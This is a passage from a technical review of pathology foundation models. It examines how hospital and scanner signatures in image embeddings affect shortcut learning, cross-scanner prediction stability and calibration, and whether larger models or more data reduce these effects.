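The margins predicted shortcut losses only roughly. In the shortcut test on slides from the training centres, MOOZY lost 6.5% of its above-chance accuracy on average, PRISM 7.8%, TITAN 18.9% and Prov-GigaPath 24.5%. MOOZY lost the least despite its negative median. Having PANDA, the public collection the biopsies came from, in its pretraining data may have helped. Four models are too few to establish a relationship between margins and losses.

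A harder version of the test divides 3,000 biopsies into six grade groups, which describe how aggressive the cancer looks. All four models then had negative medians, from −0.47 to −0.09. Adjacent grades look alike, so the biological differences are weaker relative to the hospital differences than when cancer is compared with benign tissue. But Grisi and colleagues caution against attributing the whole change to the finer labels. Another reason is that, with six classes and two centres, each slide has five times as many potential OS neighbours as SO neighbours. The five closest out of 1,250 slides will tend to be nearer than the five closest out of 250, even if neither grade nor centre has any influence.

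Ebbert and Della Corte's PANDA-PLUS-Bench also uses prostate biopsies from PANDA, but all nine of its slides came from Radboud, so it measures signatures of individual slides within one hospital. The task is to sort 2,770 tiles into benign tissue and Gleason patterns 3, 4 and 5, which pathologists assign by how disordered the glands look. The difference between patterns 3 and 4 can decide whether a patient is treated or only monitored.

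A k-NN classifier using embeddings from seven encoders was 72 to 80% accurate when training and test tiles came from the same slide, but only 47 to 60% accurate when trained on eight slides and tested on the ninth. The slide could be identified 81 to 90% of the time, against 11% by chance, and remained highly identifiable after the tiles were converted to greyscale. With every encoder, more than half of a tile's 50 nearest neighbours came from its own slide.

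These results show how much tiles from one slide resemble each other, but not all of the fall in accuracy is due to technical signatures. Slides also differ in their mix of patterns. Based on the published tile counts, always answering with a slide's most common pattern would score about 55% without using the image, while always answering pattern 4, the most common overall, would score about 46%. Tiles from one slide may also show parts of the same tumour. On unfamiliar slides, six of the seven encoders scored only 47 to 52%, close to the 46% from always answering pattern 4.

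The exception was HistoEncoder, an encoder trained on prostate tissue. It had the highest accuracy on unfamiliar slides, 60%, yet its embeddings also made the slide easiest to identify. An encoder whose embeddings reveal the slide therefore does not necessarily predict worse than others. HistoEncoder also received larger tiles than the other encoders, so its lead may come partly from each tile showing more of the gland.

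### A measure that needs no diagnoses

*Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (Meseguer, del Amor and Naranjo, 2025) proposed the Foundation Model Silhouette Index, a score that uses only hospital labels. The data were 621 slides of six types of skin tumour from two Spanish hospitals, 266 from Valencia and 355 from Granada.

1. Average the embeddings of all tiles on a slide to obtain one embedding per slide.
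2. Reduce these embeddings to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep close neighbours together on a flat map.
3. For each slide, calculate the silhouette (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is the average distance to slides from its own hospital and b the average distance to slides from the other. The index is the mean over all slides.

A silhouette value near 0 means the two hospitals' slides overlap on the map, and a value near 1 means they form separate clusters. Across eight encoders, the value ranged from 0.028 for KEEP to 0.686 for PLIP. Higher values were strongly correlated with lower robustness on the ratio index (absolute correlation 0.89). This agrees with Grisi and colleagues' finding that recognising the hospital is enough to rank encoders. However, t-SNE distorts larger distances, so the exact values depend partly on the particular map.

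Meseguer and colleagues also used two kinds of classifier to identify the tumour type. One compares a slide's average embedding with the average for each type, so it depends directly on distances. The other is trained to weight the most useful tiles more heavily. Encoders with a stronger hospital signature tended to have lower accuracy. The silhouette index accounted for 43% of the variation in accuracy between encoders with the distance-based classifier and 35% with the trained one, which is consistent with training partly compensating for a signature. With only eight encoders, though, neither relationship would be statistically significant by conventional standards, and both may be largely due to PLIP, which had the strongest signature and the lowest accuracy.

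Virchow2 had the highest accuracy with both classifiers, although three encoders had lower silhouette scores. A weak signature does not guarantee that an encoder captures the tissue well, as was also the case with DINOv2-B on Camelyon. Without diagnoses, the index also can't distinguish a technical signature from a difference in patients. Dermatofibromas, which are benign tumours, made up 38% of the slides from Valencia and 26% of those from Granada, which could separate the hospitals slightly even if they had prepared their slides identically. Valencia also used a Roche scanner and Granada a Philips one, so the index combines the effects of the scanner with those of every other difference between the hospitals.

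## The same tissue scanned on different scanners

Scanning one glass slide on several machines can show how much of a signature comes from the scanner. Comparing hospitals cannot, because they usually differ in their scanners, stains and patients all at once. When a slide is rescanned, the patient, fixation, section thickness, dyes and cells stay the same, and only the optics, light source, sensor, focus and manufacturer's software change. If two well-aligned images of the same tissue have different embeddings, the difference must come from digitisation.

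Three collections built this way provide much of the evidence. PLISM, which Schoenpflug and colleagues used to choose their simulated stains, contains 91 whole-slide images. Its developers cut neighbouring slices from a tissue microarray, a block that holds small samples of 46 tissue types, then stained each slice with one of 13 H&E protocols and scanned it on seven scanners. SCORPION contains ten aligned regions from each of 48 slides, scanned on five scanners. CHIME Multiscanner comes from *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models* (Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026). It contains 384 breast cancer slides from one Stockholm hospital, one per patient, each scanned on five devices. Two of the devices are the same Hamamatsu model, so they serve as a control.

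### Finding the matching tile

*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* includes a retrieval test on PLISM. The test takes a tile from one scanner and ranks 256 tiles from another scanner by the similarity of their embeddings. One of the 256 shows exactly the same tissue, and the encoder succeeds if that tile ranks first. Random guessing would succeed 0.4% of the time. A second version keeps the scanner fixed and changes the stain. The table gives results for seven encoders before retraining, along with their average PathoROB index on three datasets.

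| Encoder | Match found across scanners | Match found across stains | PathoROB index |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-optimus-0 | 97.8% | 83.0% | 0.80 |
| UNI2-h | 93.9% | 76.1% | 0.76 |
| OpenMidnight 1.1 | 86.8% | 68.2% | 0.60 |
| Phikon-v2 | 85.8% | 69.6% | 0.47 |
| Virchow2 | 85.4% | 69.6% | 0.86 |
| Virchow | 75.8% | 59.7% | 0.82 |
| Midnight-12k | 75.2% | 56.0% | 0.76 |

All seven encoders did worse across stains than across scanners, but this does not show that stain affects embeddings more than the scanner does. PLISM has only one slice per staining protocol, so any comparison of two stains also compares two neighbouring slices, which have the same tissue type and local architecture but not exactly the same cells. Separating the effect of the stain from that of the slice would require neighbouring slices with the same stain.

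A model can have a high retrieval rate and still carry a strong scanner signature. All 256 candidates come from one scanner and the query tile comes from another, so no candidate resembles the query because they share a scanner. In an archive with slides from several scanners, tiles from the query's own scanner could push the true match far down the list. This may be why the retrieval rates bear so little relation to the PathoROB index, which compares the influence of tissue and hospital on the embeddings. Phikon-v2 has the lowest index of the seven models but finds more matches across scanners than both Virchow models.

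Thiringer and colleagues ran a similar test on whole slides. They averaged each slide's tile embeddings and checked whether the nearest of the 384 slides from another scanner was the same physical slide. Between the Grundium Ocus20 and the Philips scanner, CONCHv1.5 found the right slide 81.8% of the time and Phikon-v2 only 25.8%. Between the two Hamamatsu devices, every encoder was almost perfect, so the errors come from differences between scanner models, not from rescanning itself. Whole slides are probably harder to match than PLISM tiles because averaging makes the 384 breast tumours look more alike but does not remove the scanner's effect, which is present in every tile.

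A network trained on everyday photographs looked more robust than it was, as DINOv2-B did on Camelyon. It had the smallest distances between scans of the same slide, but only because it placed all slides close together. It ranked near the bottom at finding the right slide.

### Hospitals that share a scanner

Part of what earlier sections called a hospital signature may be a scanner signature. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* plots Phikon-v2's embeddings of Camelyon tiles from five Dutch hospitals along their main directions of variation. Slides from Radboud and two other hospitals were scanned with the same scanner model, a 3DHistech P250, and their embeddings formed one cloud. Utrecht used a Hamamatsu scanner and the fifth hospital a Philips one, and each hospital's embeddings formed a separate cloud.

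The team also clustered the full embeddings and compared the clusters with the hospitals using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when two groupings are identical and about 0 when they agree only by chance. The clusters scored 0.46 against the hospitals and 0.00 against whether the tile contained tumour. If each hospital had supplied the same number of tiles, a clustering that matched the three scanners exactly would score 0.48 against the five hospitals. The observed 0.46 is therefore about the value expected if Phikon-v2's embeddings grouped by scanner and ignored every other difference between the hospitals.

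Kömen and colleagues' tumour probes learned to associate tumour with Radboud in the Camelyon shortcut experiments. Radboud and Utrecht also used different scanners, so the probes may have relied largely on the scanner difference. The plot does not show that the three hospitals' embeddings are identical, and a linear probe might still distinguish them by fainter differences in staining. Phikon-v2 has one of the strongest hospital signatures on Camelyon, so other encoders' embeddings may group differently.

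### Stable rankings, shifting probabilities

Thiringer and colleagues then tested whether the scanner affects predictions. They used 14 encoders, 13 of them made for pathology, and trained networks on TCGA breast cancer slides to predict three receptors (ER, PR and HER2) and the tumour's grade. They repeated the training ten times for each encoder and task, then applied every network to all five scans of the Stockholm slides.

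AUROC hardly changed between scanners for most tasks, although grading was consistently somewhat worse on the Grundium Ocus20. But the networks often classified the same patient differently depending on the scanner, so a developer who looked only at AUROC would probably have wrongly concluded that they were robust. Agreement between scanners, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), ranged from about 0.4 for Phikon-v2 on HER2 to 0.85 for CONCHv1.5 on ER.

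The two results are compatible because predicted probabilities can all rise or fall without changing the AUROC. When Thiringer and colleagues plotted each patient's probability on one scanner against the probability on another, they found systematic shifts for most pairs of scanners, which they describe as a loss of calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the patients to whom it assigns a 30% probability have the condition. The plots don't include outcomes, but the patients are the same on every scanner, so if the average probability differs between two scanners, the model must be miscalibrated on at least one of them.

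An invented example shows how this affects patients. A tool checks 1,000 patients for aggressive tumours, which 300 of them have. It outputs the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability of an aggressive tumour. On the first scanner, the log-odds are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +1 for patients with an aggressive tumour and −1 for the others. The tool classifies a patient as positive when p exceeds 0.5, which is when the log-odds exceed 0. A second scanner lowers every patient's log-odds by the same amount.

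| | First scanner | Second scanner, shift of −0.5 | Second scanner, shift of −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Probability for a patient at 0.50 on the first scanner | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Patients called positive | 363 | 254 | 166 |
| Aggressive tumours found (of 300) | 252 | 207 | 150 |
| False alarms (of 700) | 111 | 47 | 16 |
| Kappa with the first scanner | – | 0.74 | 0.49 |

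With a shift of −1, the tool misses another 102 aggressive tumours, although its AUROC is unchanged. The kappa values fall within the range that Thiringer and colleagues measured, so shifts of this size could produce the disagreement they found. Random variation between scans of the same slide could also lower kappa. A hospital can correct a uniform shift by setting a separate threshold for each scanner, but that would not help with random variation.

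Pooling the results from both scanners would reveal part of the problem. If each scanner were used for half the patients in each group, a shift of −1 would lower the AUROC for all 1,000 patients only slightly, to 0.90, even though the tool would find 84% of aggressive tumours on one scanner and 50% on the other.

### Mutation predictions on six scanners

Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues at the company Lunit (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, also found that predictions varied with the scanner. To test ScanGen, a training loss that penalises differences between scans of the same specimen, they built a benchmark of 323 lung cancer specimens scanned on six machines, and again on one of them at half the magnification. The task was to predict mutations in the EGFR gene, which help determine treatment. They trained on public slides and tested on 224 of the specimens.

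The coefficient of variation for each specimen is the standard deviation of the model's raw outputs across the six scanners, divided by the absolute value of their mean. Without ScanGen, the average over all specimens ranged from 0.32 for H-Optimus-0 to 0.45 for Prov-GigaPath. H-Optimus-0 also had the highest AUROC of the five encoders, at 0.82 compared with 0.73 to 0.74 for the others. Changing only the magnification gave coefficients of 0.12 to 0.17.

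These coefficients are calculated from the model's raw outputs, so they do not translate directly into changes in probability. Because the outputs can be positive or negative, their mean can be close to zero, and dividing by it gives a very large coefficient. A specimen whose outputs average 2 with a standard deviation of 0.4 has a coefficient of 0.2, while one that averages 0.1 with the same standard deviation has a coefficient of 4. The average coefficient can therefore depend heavily on a few borderline specimens. The scanner is most likely to change the result for these specimens, but the average exaggerates how much the typical output varies.

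The benchmark also shows that plots of the embeddings are not enough to judge robustness. UNI was the only encoder without visible scanner clusters in two-dimensional plots of the slide embeddings, but its coefficient of 0.40 was higher than those of Phikon and H-Optimus-0. With H-Optimus-0, combining the tiles by an attention-based method instead of a plain average lowered the coefficient from 0.32 to 0.25 and left the AUROC almost unchanged.

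Some finished tools vary much less. *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model* reports AUROCs of 0.870, 0.877 and 0.884 for another EGFR model on slides from one health system scanned on three machines, although AUROC alone would miss a shift in the scores. *Validation of MSIntuit as an AI-based pre-screening tool for MSI detection* compares the scores directly. MSIntuit screens colorectal cancer slides for microsatellite instability, and its scores for the same slides on two scanners had a correlation of 0.98 and a mean difference of 0.01. The AUROC was 0.88 on both scanners. Scores from an alternative that used a network trained on everyday photographs had a correlation of only 0.82. Scores can therefore be stable across scanners, at least for one task and one pair of scanners.

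### A more favourable result for sarcomas

Chai and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion about foundation models in a study where 30 laboratories stained slices of the same tumours. They trained classifiers to distinguish 14 types of soft tissue tumour, using six foundation models and, for comparison, an ordinary convolutional network. The training slides came from one London hospital and were scanned on one scanner model.

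To isolate the scanner's effect, they took eight cases of each tumour type, all stained at that hospital, and scanned every slide on three scanners (Aperio, Hamamatsu and 3DHistech). They trained one classifier on each scanner's images of the same slides and tested all three on Aperio images. With UNI-v2 and TITAN, accuracy stayed high regardless of which scanner the training images came from. With CONCH-v1.5, Virchow, PRISM and the convolutional network, it dropped noticeably when the training images came from a scanner other than the Aperio. CONCH-v1.5 was one of the steadiest encoders in Thiringer and colleagues' study. With only eight cases per tumour type, chance may explain some of the difference between encoders, but the two studies do not support a common ranking.

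Staining also affected accuracy. On test slides from the home laboratory, the foundation models' accuracy averaged 88 to 94% across the 14 diagnoses. It averaged 74 to 87% on 813 slides that mostly came from other laboratories but were scanned on the same type of scanner. The convolutional network's accuracy fell from 82 to 47%. The 813 slides came from different patients, so harder cases may explain part of the fall. Adding 121 slides from the wider group of laboratories to the training data significantly improved three of the six foundation models.

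Chai and colleagues also plotted the embeddings of the slices that the 30 laboratories had stained. UNI-v2's embeddings grouped by diagnosis, then split within each diagnosis into three clusters, one per scanner. The embeddings of TITAN, a whole-slide model, showed very little separation by scanner, and neither model's embeddings grouped by laboratory. All slices of a given diagnosis came from a single block of tissue, so the diagnosis clusters could reflect individual tumours as much as diagnoses. The scanner clusters are more convincing because the three clusters within a diagnosis contain the same physical slides. They agree with the Camelyon plot, where hospitals with the same scanner model overlapped.

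The favourable conclusion rests mainly on accuracy, and Chai and colleagues did not examine how probabilities shift. Many of the 14 tumours also look quite different from one another. A scanner can move the embedding of an obvious case some distance before the diagnosis changes. But when a model predicts receptor status or a mutation from an H&E slide, many patients lie close to the decision boundary. Both studies' conclusions can therefore be correct for their own tasks.

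### How far the shift is a constant offset

Stable rankings and shifted probabilities would both follow if a scanner moved every embedding by the same amount in the same direction. Suppose a linear classifier gives an embedding z the score w·z + b, where w holds the weights and b is a constant. If a second scanner adds a fixed offset o to every embedding, the new score is

w·(z + o) + b = (w·z + b) + w·o.

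Every patient's score changes by w·o, as in the invented example. This is only approximate for the networks that combine a slide's tiles, because they are not fully linear.

Hou and Huang (2026), in *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, tested directly on SCORPION whether changing the scanner shifts embeddings by a constant offset. They used two small encoders, Prost40M and DistillPath, with a Leica scanner as the reference. For each of the other four scanners, they estimated the average shift from the reference on 32 slides, subtracted it from the embeddings of eight other slides, and measured how far these still lay from the embeddings of the reference scans. If the offset were constant, this distance would be close to zero.

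| Average distance to the reference scan | Prost40M | DistillPath |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 18.7 | 17.6 |
| After subtracting the scanner's average shift | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| After a fitted linear correction that varies with the embedding | 9.6 | 14.4 |
| After subtracting the average shift of other scanners | 15.9 | 15.8 |

Subtracting the scanner's own average shift shortened the distance by 39% for Prost40M and 21% for DistillPath. Squared distances are a better guide to the constant offset's share of the shift, because the squared sizes of the offset and the variation around it add up to the squared size of the whole. Measured this way, the offset accounts for roughly 60% of the shift in Prost40M and 40% in DistillPath. It is substantial in both encoders, but the shift as a whole varies too much to be called "near-constant".

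The rest of the shift depends partly on the tissue. A linear correction that varies with the embedding did better than a constant one for Prost40M, but slightly worse for DistillPath. The shift also depends a little on the slide, since Hou and Huang's method, which estimates the shift from other regions of the same slide, was slightly less accurate when it used regions from another slide on the same scanner. The offset also differs between scanners. Correcting with the average shift of the other scanners removed much less of the distance than correcting with the scanner's own shift.

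Some of the remaining distance may come from small alignment errors and differences in focus rather than from the scanner model. These would separate two scans even on identical machines, and the experiment has no such pair as a control. It also covers only 48 slides and two encoders with 384-dimensional embeddings, so the shares could be quite different for a large encoder such as Virchow2.

Thiringer and colleagues found that the average cosine distance between patients differed from scanner to scanner. This doesn't settle whether the scanners differ by more than a constant offset, because an offset alone can make one scanner's slides look much more tightly packed than another's. Adding the same vector to every embedding leaves the straight-line distances between them unchanged, but it can change their cosine distances, which depend on the angles between embeddings as seen from the origin.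 For example, the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine distance of 1. Adding (2, 2) to both gives (3, 2) and (2, 3), and the distance falls to 0.08.

### Recognising the scanner in images of blood cells

A scanner can be easy to recognise from the embeddings without affecting the classifier's score, as in the earlier two-number example. In the formula above, this happens when the offset o is at right angles to the classifier's weights w, so that w·o is zero.

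Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, compared the two directly for white blood cells, using four public datasets of single-cell images, each from a different imaging system. The datasets contain different cells rather than rescans of the same ones, so they also differ in patients, laboratories and stains, and "scanner" here means the whole source of the images.

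Every dataset had the same mix of five cell types. Linear probes trained on the embeddings of 11 encoders identified the scanner with 99.0 to 100% accuracy (guessing would score 25%) and the cell type with 78 to 97% accuracy (guessing would score 20%). Even among cells of a single type, scanner accuracy averaged 99%, so the result does not depend on how common each cell type was.

The encoders nevertheless differed greatly in how well they worked on a new scanner. In a larger comparison of 15 encoders, Sharma and Tapadiva trained cell classifiers on one dataset, where all scored between 0.98 and 1.00 on macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over cell types). On the dataset that differed most, the scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.70. How accurately a probe recognised the scanner was almost unrelated to how much an encoder's score fell on other datasets (rank correlation −0.09). Recognition was within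 one percentage point of perfect for every encoder, so it varied too little to predict the drop. Grisi and colleagues' hospital probe did rank encoders well on Camelyon, but it was a k-NN probe, which does not reach near-perfect accuracy as easily.

The scanner signal affected some of the classifiers. When the team removed the three directions that best separated the datasets and retrained, macro-F1 rose by 0.06 on average on new scanners and did not fall on the original one. This is consistent with offsets causing part of the loss. The gain reached 0.15 for DINOv2-S, a general-purpose encoder, but was at most 0.05 for the DinoBloom encoders, which are specialised for blood cells. On the most different dataset, a DinoBloom classifier labelled 57% of lymphocytes as neutrophils, and removing a few shared directions did little to correct such errors.

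Calibration worsened along with accuracy. The average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy was 0.004 on the original dataset and 0.35 on the others. A standard correction, which rescales all the log-odds by one factor, reduced the gap only to 0.32 when the team fitted the factor on the original dataset. Fitting it on labelled images from the new scanner reduced the gap to 0.07, so a laboratory that changes its scanner may need its own labelled cases before it can trust a model's confidence.

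## Whether bigger models and more data remove the signature

Hospitals could avoid some of this recalibration if newer encoders no longer recorded where an image came from. Encoders have grown, and the 20 pathology encoders that Grisi and colleagues compared range from 22 million to 1.13 billion parameters and were pretrained on about 2,000 to 3.1 million slides.

Kömen and colleagues explain in their paper on the PathoROB benchmark that larger models and more data might help because an encoder that has seen similar tumours in many different stains could learn to ignore the stain. But self-supervised training also captures technical differences, so a larger encoder might record more of everything, including the hospital signature. A third possibility is that the signature survives, but the encoder describes the tissue so much more fully that the hospital has less influence on which embeddings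 lie close together. Each possibility would produce a different combination of results on a linear probe and on the PathoROB index, which scores from 0 to 1 how often biology outweighs the hospital among a tile's neighbours.

| Effect of growth | Linear probe for the hospital | PathoROB index |
|---|---|---|
| The encoder learns to ignore the hospital | Less accurate | Rises |
| The encoder records more detail of every kind | As accurate or more so | Stays level or falls |
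| The tissue signal outgrows the hospital signal | As accurate | Rises |

### Successive versions of one encoder

The table gives Grisi and colleagues' Camelyon results for five pairs of encoder versions, each pair from the same developer. Hospital accuracy comes from a k-NN probe, and CRoMa is the distance-based margin, which is positive when biology dominates.

| Versions | Parameters (millions) | Pretraining slides | PathoROB index | Hospital accuracy | Median CRoMa |
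|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNI → UNI2-h | 307 → 681 | 100,000 → over 350,000 | 0.108 → 0.515 | 99.9% → 98.6% | −0.03 → 0.04 |
| Virchow → Virchow2 | 632 → 632 | 1.5 million → 3.1 million | 0.751 → 0.806 | 94.4% → 95.7% | 0.16 → 0.20 |
| H-optimus-0 → H-optimus-1 | 1,100 → 1,100 | 500,000 → over 1 million | 0.659 → 0.664 | 96.5% → 97.8% | 0.05 → 0.08 |
| Phikon → Phikon-v2 | 86 → 307 | 6,000 → 58,000 | 0.009 → 0.019 | 100.0% → 99.9% | −0.20 → −0.21 |
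| Hibou-B → Hibou-L | 86 → 307 | over 1 million for both | 0.057 → 0.013 | 99.9% → 100.0% | −0.09 → −0.44 |

The hospital did not become much harder to recognise in any pair. It became slightly easier to recognise with Virchow2 and H-optimus-1, even though the index rose. This would be expected if the tissue signal had grown, and the accuracy of a k-NN probe for tumour did rise slightly between the two Virchow models, from 98.0 to 98.8%.

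The index is a misleading measure of how much each pair of models changed. UNI2-h's index is almost five times UNI's, but the distances changed only modestly. For a typical tile, the competing tiles of other tissue from the same hospital were about 6% closer than matching tissue from the other hospital in UNI's embeddings and about 8% farther away in UNI2-h's. Hibou's index fell by only 0.044 because it was already close to zero, but its distances changed far more. Matching tissue from the other hospital was 1.2 times as far away as the competing tiles in Hibou-B's embeddings and 2.6 times as far in Hibou-L's.

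The changes were mostly in the same direction on the other two datasets. The index rose for UNI, Virchow and H-optimus on both the TCGA dataset and Tolkach ESCA, and fell for Hibou and Phikon on both. Phikon's index fell from 0.577 to 0.550 on TCGA and from 0.772 to 0.741 on Tolkach ESCA, so its tiny gain on Camelyon means little. De Jong and colleagues' ratio index also rose for UNI and Virchow and fell for Phikon. Phikon-v2 has more than three times as many parameters as Phikon, and its developers trained it on almost ten times as many slides.

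De Jong and colleagues also trained a linear probe (logistic regression) to identify the medical centre. Its accuracy was 95.6% for UNI and 96.0% for UNI2-h, and 98.7% for Phikon and 99.3% for Phikon-v2. The difference between the two versions of each model is no larger than the variation between test folds. Accuracy for the cancer type rose from 71% with UNI to 75% with UNI2-h, and was 83% with both Phikon models. At least on this task, UNI2-h therefore seems to hold more information about the tissue than UNI and no less about the centre, while Phikon-v2 seems to hold no more of either than Phikon.

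Ebbert and Della Corte's prostate benchmark makes a similar comparison of the signatures of single slides within one hospital. Between the older and newer versions of Virchow, UNI and Phikon, accuracy in identifying a tile's slide changed by less than half a percentage point. The share of a tile's neighbours that came from its own slide fell by 0.7 to 2.6 points in all three pairs. Accuracy in grading tiles from an unfamiliar slide didn't improve in any pair. With only nine slides, the benchmark could easily miss a small improvement.

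None of these comparisons isolates the effect of size or data. UNI2-h has more parameters than UNI and was trained on more slides. Virchow2 has the same number of parameters as Virchow and was trained on about as many tiles, taken from twice as many slides, but its developers also changed the magnifications and random distortions used in training. Phikon-v2 differs from Phikon in size, data and training objective. The Hibou pair comes closest to a test of size alone, because both models used DINOv2 and the same source of slides, but Hibou-L was trained on more than twice as many tiles. This pair also had the clearest decline, so a larger encoder is not automatically more robust. A controlled experiment would train several sizes of one encoder on the same tiles, then keep the size fixed and vary the number of slides and the number of hospitals separately.

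### Correlations across encoders

Larger models and more data look more helpful when many encoders are compared at once. Ebbert and Della Corte cite a correlation of 0.692 between training data size and robustness among the 20 models in the original PathoROB study. BIFOLD reports that larger models trained on more diverse data did best in that study, along with vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text.

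A correlation of 0.692 among 20 models has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.35 to 0.87, and that assumes the models are independent, though several share a developer. The result also depends on which models are included. In the data Grisi and colleagues list for their own 20 encoders, the rank correlation between slide count and PathoROB index is only 0.37 on Camelyon and 0.25 for the average of three datasets. Without the two Hibou models, the Camelyon figure rises to 0.59. The correlation between the number of parameters and the Camelyon index is 0.50. More data and larger models tend to go with a higher index, but the relationship is too weak to predict how a particular encoder will score.

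*Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) overstates the opposite case by summarising earlier studies as finding that features encode the medical centre and scanner more prominently than biology, however much training data is used. That summary fits De Jong and colleagues' results for all but one model, but not Grisi and colleagues' median margins on Camelyon, which were mostly positive.

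The advantage of vision-language models is hard to explain by scale. CONCH has 86 million parameters, and its developers used about 21,000 slides, yet its Camelyon index of 0.662 is higher than UNI2-h's. CONCHv1.5 allows a more direct comparison because its image network started from UNI's weights before further training on 1.26 million image-caption pairs.

| Camelyon | UNI | UNI2-h | CONCHv1.5 |
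|---|---|---|---|
| PathoROB index | 0.108 | 0.515 | 0.774 |
| Hospital accuracy (k-NN) | 99.9% | 98.6% | 91.3% |
| Tumour accuracy (k-NN) | 98.2% | 98.6% | 97.1% |

The index rose much more with further training with captions than with doubling UNI's size and more than tripling its slides. This is probably because captions describe tissue and diagnoses but seldom mention the hospital, so matching images to captions favours features of the tissue. On Tolkach ESCA, where chance is 33%, the k-NN probe's accuracy at identifying the hospital fell from 82% for UNI to 60% for CONCHv1.5. The captions may not explain all of the improvement, because the captioned images also came from different sources than UNI's slides and the embedding became shorter. Training with text also does not guarantee a high index, since MUSK, another vision-language model, scores only 0.366 on Camelyon.

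### Where larger models stop helping

Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, tested whether larger encoders withstand image distortions better. They compared 12 pathology encoders and two older convolutional networks on four sets of tiles, training a single linear layer on each encoder's embeddings to recognise tumour or cancer. They then applied 11 kinds of distortion, including noise, compression, blur and changes of stain. For each test image and each permitted strength, their software searched for the version of the distortion that did the most harm. The Perturbation Performance Index (PPI) averages the resulting AUROC over all strengths τ, scaled from 0 to 1:

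PPI = ∫₀¹ AUROC(τ) dτ

If the AUROC fell steadily from 0.95 without distortion to 0.55 at full strength, the PPI would be 0.75.

The correlation between parameter count and average PPI ranged from 0.15 to 0.55 across the four datasets. Robustness improved modestly from small to medium-sized encoders and levelled off at about 300 to 600 million parameters. The three encoders with more than a billion parameters did no better than the medium-sized ones and occasionally did worse.

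In a second test, Yajnik and colleagues grouped similar tiles by their embeddings and kept each group in one fold, so that the test tiles looked unlike the training tiles. Model size again correlated only weakly with AUROC (0.22), and the correlation could be due to chance (p = 0.096). Beyond 600 million parameters, AUROC fell slightly as size increased, but the confidence interval for the slope reached zero. Yajnik and colleagues conclude that the quality and diversity of the data now matter more than size. Their results support the claim about size, although the plateau depends heavily on three very large models. They did not vary the data, so its greater importance remains a conjecture.

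The PPI also measures something different from a site signature. Phikon-v2 and EXAONEPath were among the most robust encoders in this test, but Phikon-v2 has one of the lowest PathoROB indices, and De Jong and colleagues' logistic regression identified the medical centre from EXAONEPath's embeddings 98.7% of the time. Yajnik and colleagues did not deliberately tie the diagnosis to the hospital, so the signature, however strong, would have done little to help their linear layer predict the diagnosis. An encoder can therefore be robust to artificial stain changes and still be prone to hospital shortcuts.

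### A photograph model and a model trained only on TCGA

DINOv2-B, which was trained on natural images rather than pathology slides, has a Camelyon index of 0.561, higher than 12 of the 20 pathology encoders. This suggests that training on pathology data doesn't teach encoders to ignore the hospital. But the comparison makes DINOv2-B look better than it is, because an encoder that captures less of both tissue and hospital mixes different kinds of tile among the nearest neighbours, which pulls the index towards 0.5. On the TCGA dataset, where the task is to tell cancer types apart, DINOv2-B scored 0.540 and beat only Prost40M.

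Compared with DINOv2-B, a useful baseline, the embeddings of UNI, Phikon and Hibou describe tumours better but also depend far more on the hospital. Pathology pretraining evidently strengthened both the tumour and hospital signals in these encoders, and it strengthened the hospital signal more.

Midnight-12k's robustness is hard to explain by dataset size. Its developers trained it on about 12,000 slides, all from TCGA, yet it has the highest median CRoMa on two benchmarks, 0.40 on the TCGA dataset and 0.58 on Tolkach ESCA. The next-best encoder on the TCGA dataset reached 0.16. By the PathoROB index, Midnight-12k ranks first on the TCGA dataset but fifth on Tolkach ESCA, and it scores 0.478 on Camelyon, just below break-even.

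Familiarity with TCGA explains part of this. Grisi and colleagues checked using TCGA cases from Tolkach ESCA that the main comparison left out. They calculated how much farther away non-matching tissue from the same hospital was than matching tissue from other hospitals, and compared this ratio between the TCGA cases and the rest. For Midnight-12k, the ratio was 2.5 times as high on the TCGA cases. The median was 1.36 times as high for the nine encoders with TCGA in their pretraining data and 1.26 times for the others. Even DINOv2-B's ratio was 1.21 times as high, so the TCGA cases must be somewhat easier for every encoder. But Midnight-12k also led on the cases from outside TCGA.

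Phikon was also trained only on TCGA slides, but its index is lower than Midnight-12k's on all three datasets and almost zero on Camelyon. The variety of hospitals in TCGA therefore did not by itself make Phikon robust. Midnight-12k has about 13 times as many parameters and was trained with a different method, and either difference could explain the gap.

The Virchow models show that having many contributing hospitals isn't necessary either. According to Grisi and colleagues, the models' training slides came from a single cancer centre, Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York, although a referral centre's archive may include slides prepared at other hospitals. The usual training loss may explain this, because it compares crops of one image and never brings together similar tumours from different hospitals. Adding hospitals may even make the signature more useful for telling images apart.

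Data can also be diverse in tissue types rather than hospitals. *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* (2025) concluded that diverse data mattered more than volume, but it measured performance on diagnostic and prognostic tasks, not site signatures. Its supplement scores the diversity of four encoders' data by Shannon entropy, which is higher when data are spread more evenly over more categories. The categories here are probably tissue types. UNI scored highest at 4.03, followed by Virchow2 at 3.97, Virchow at 3.31 and Prov-GigaPath at 2.21. UNI also has the lowest Camelyon index of the four.

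### Atlas 2

In *Atlas 2*, Alber, Milbich and colleagues (2026) report that their model of the same name had the highest robustness scores of any encoder they compared. Aignostics and its partners trained the 2-billion-parameter model on 5.5 million slides from the Charité in Berlin, LMU Munich and the Mayo Clinic, and called it the largest tile-level pathology model to date. The table compares it with its predecessor, Atlas, and with Virchow2. The last row averages four measures of how well an encoder's embeddings of the same tissue agree across the scanners and stains in PLISM; higher is better.

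| | Atlas | Virchow2 | Atlas 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
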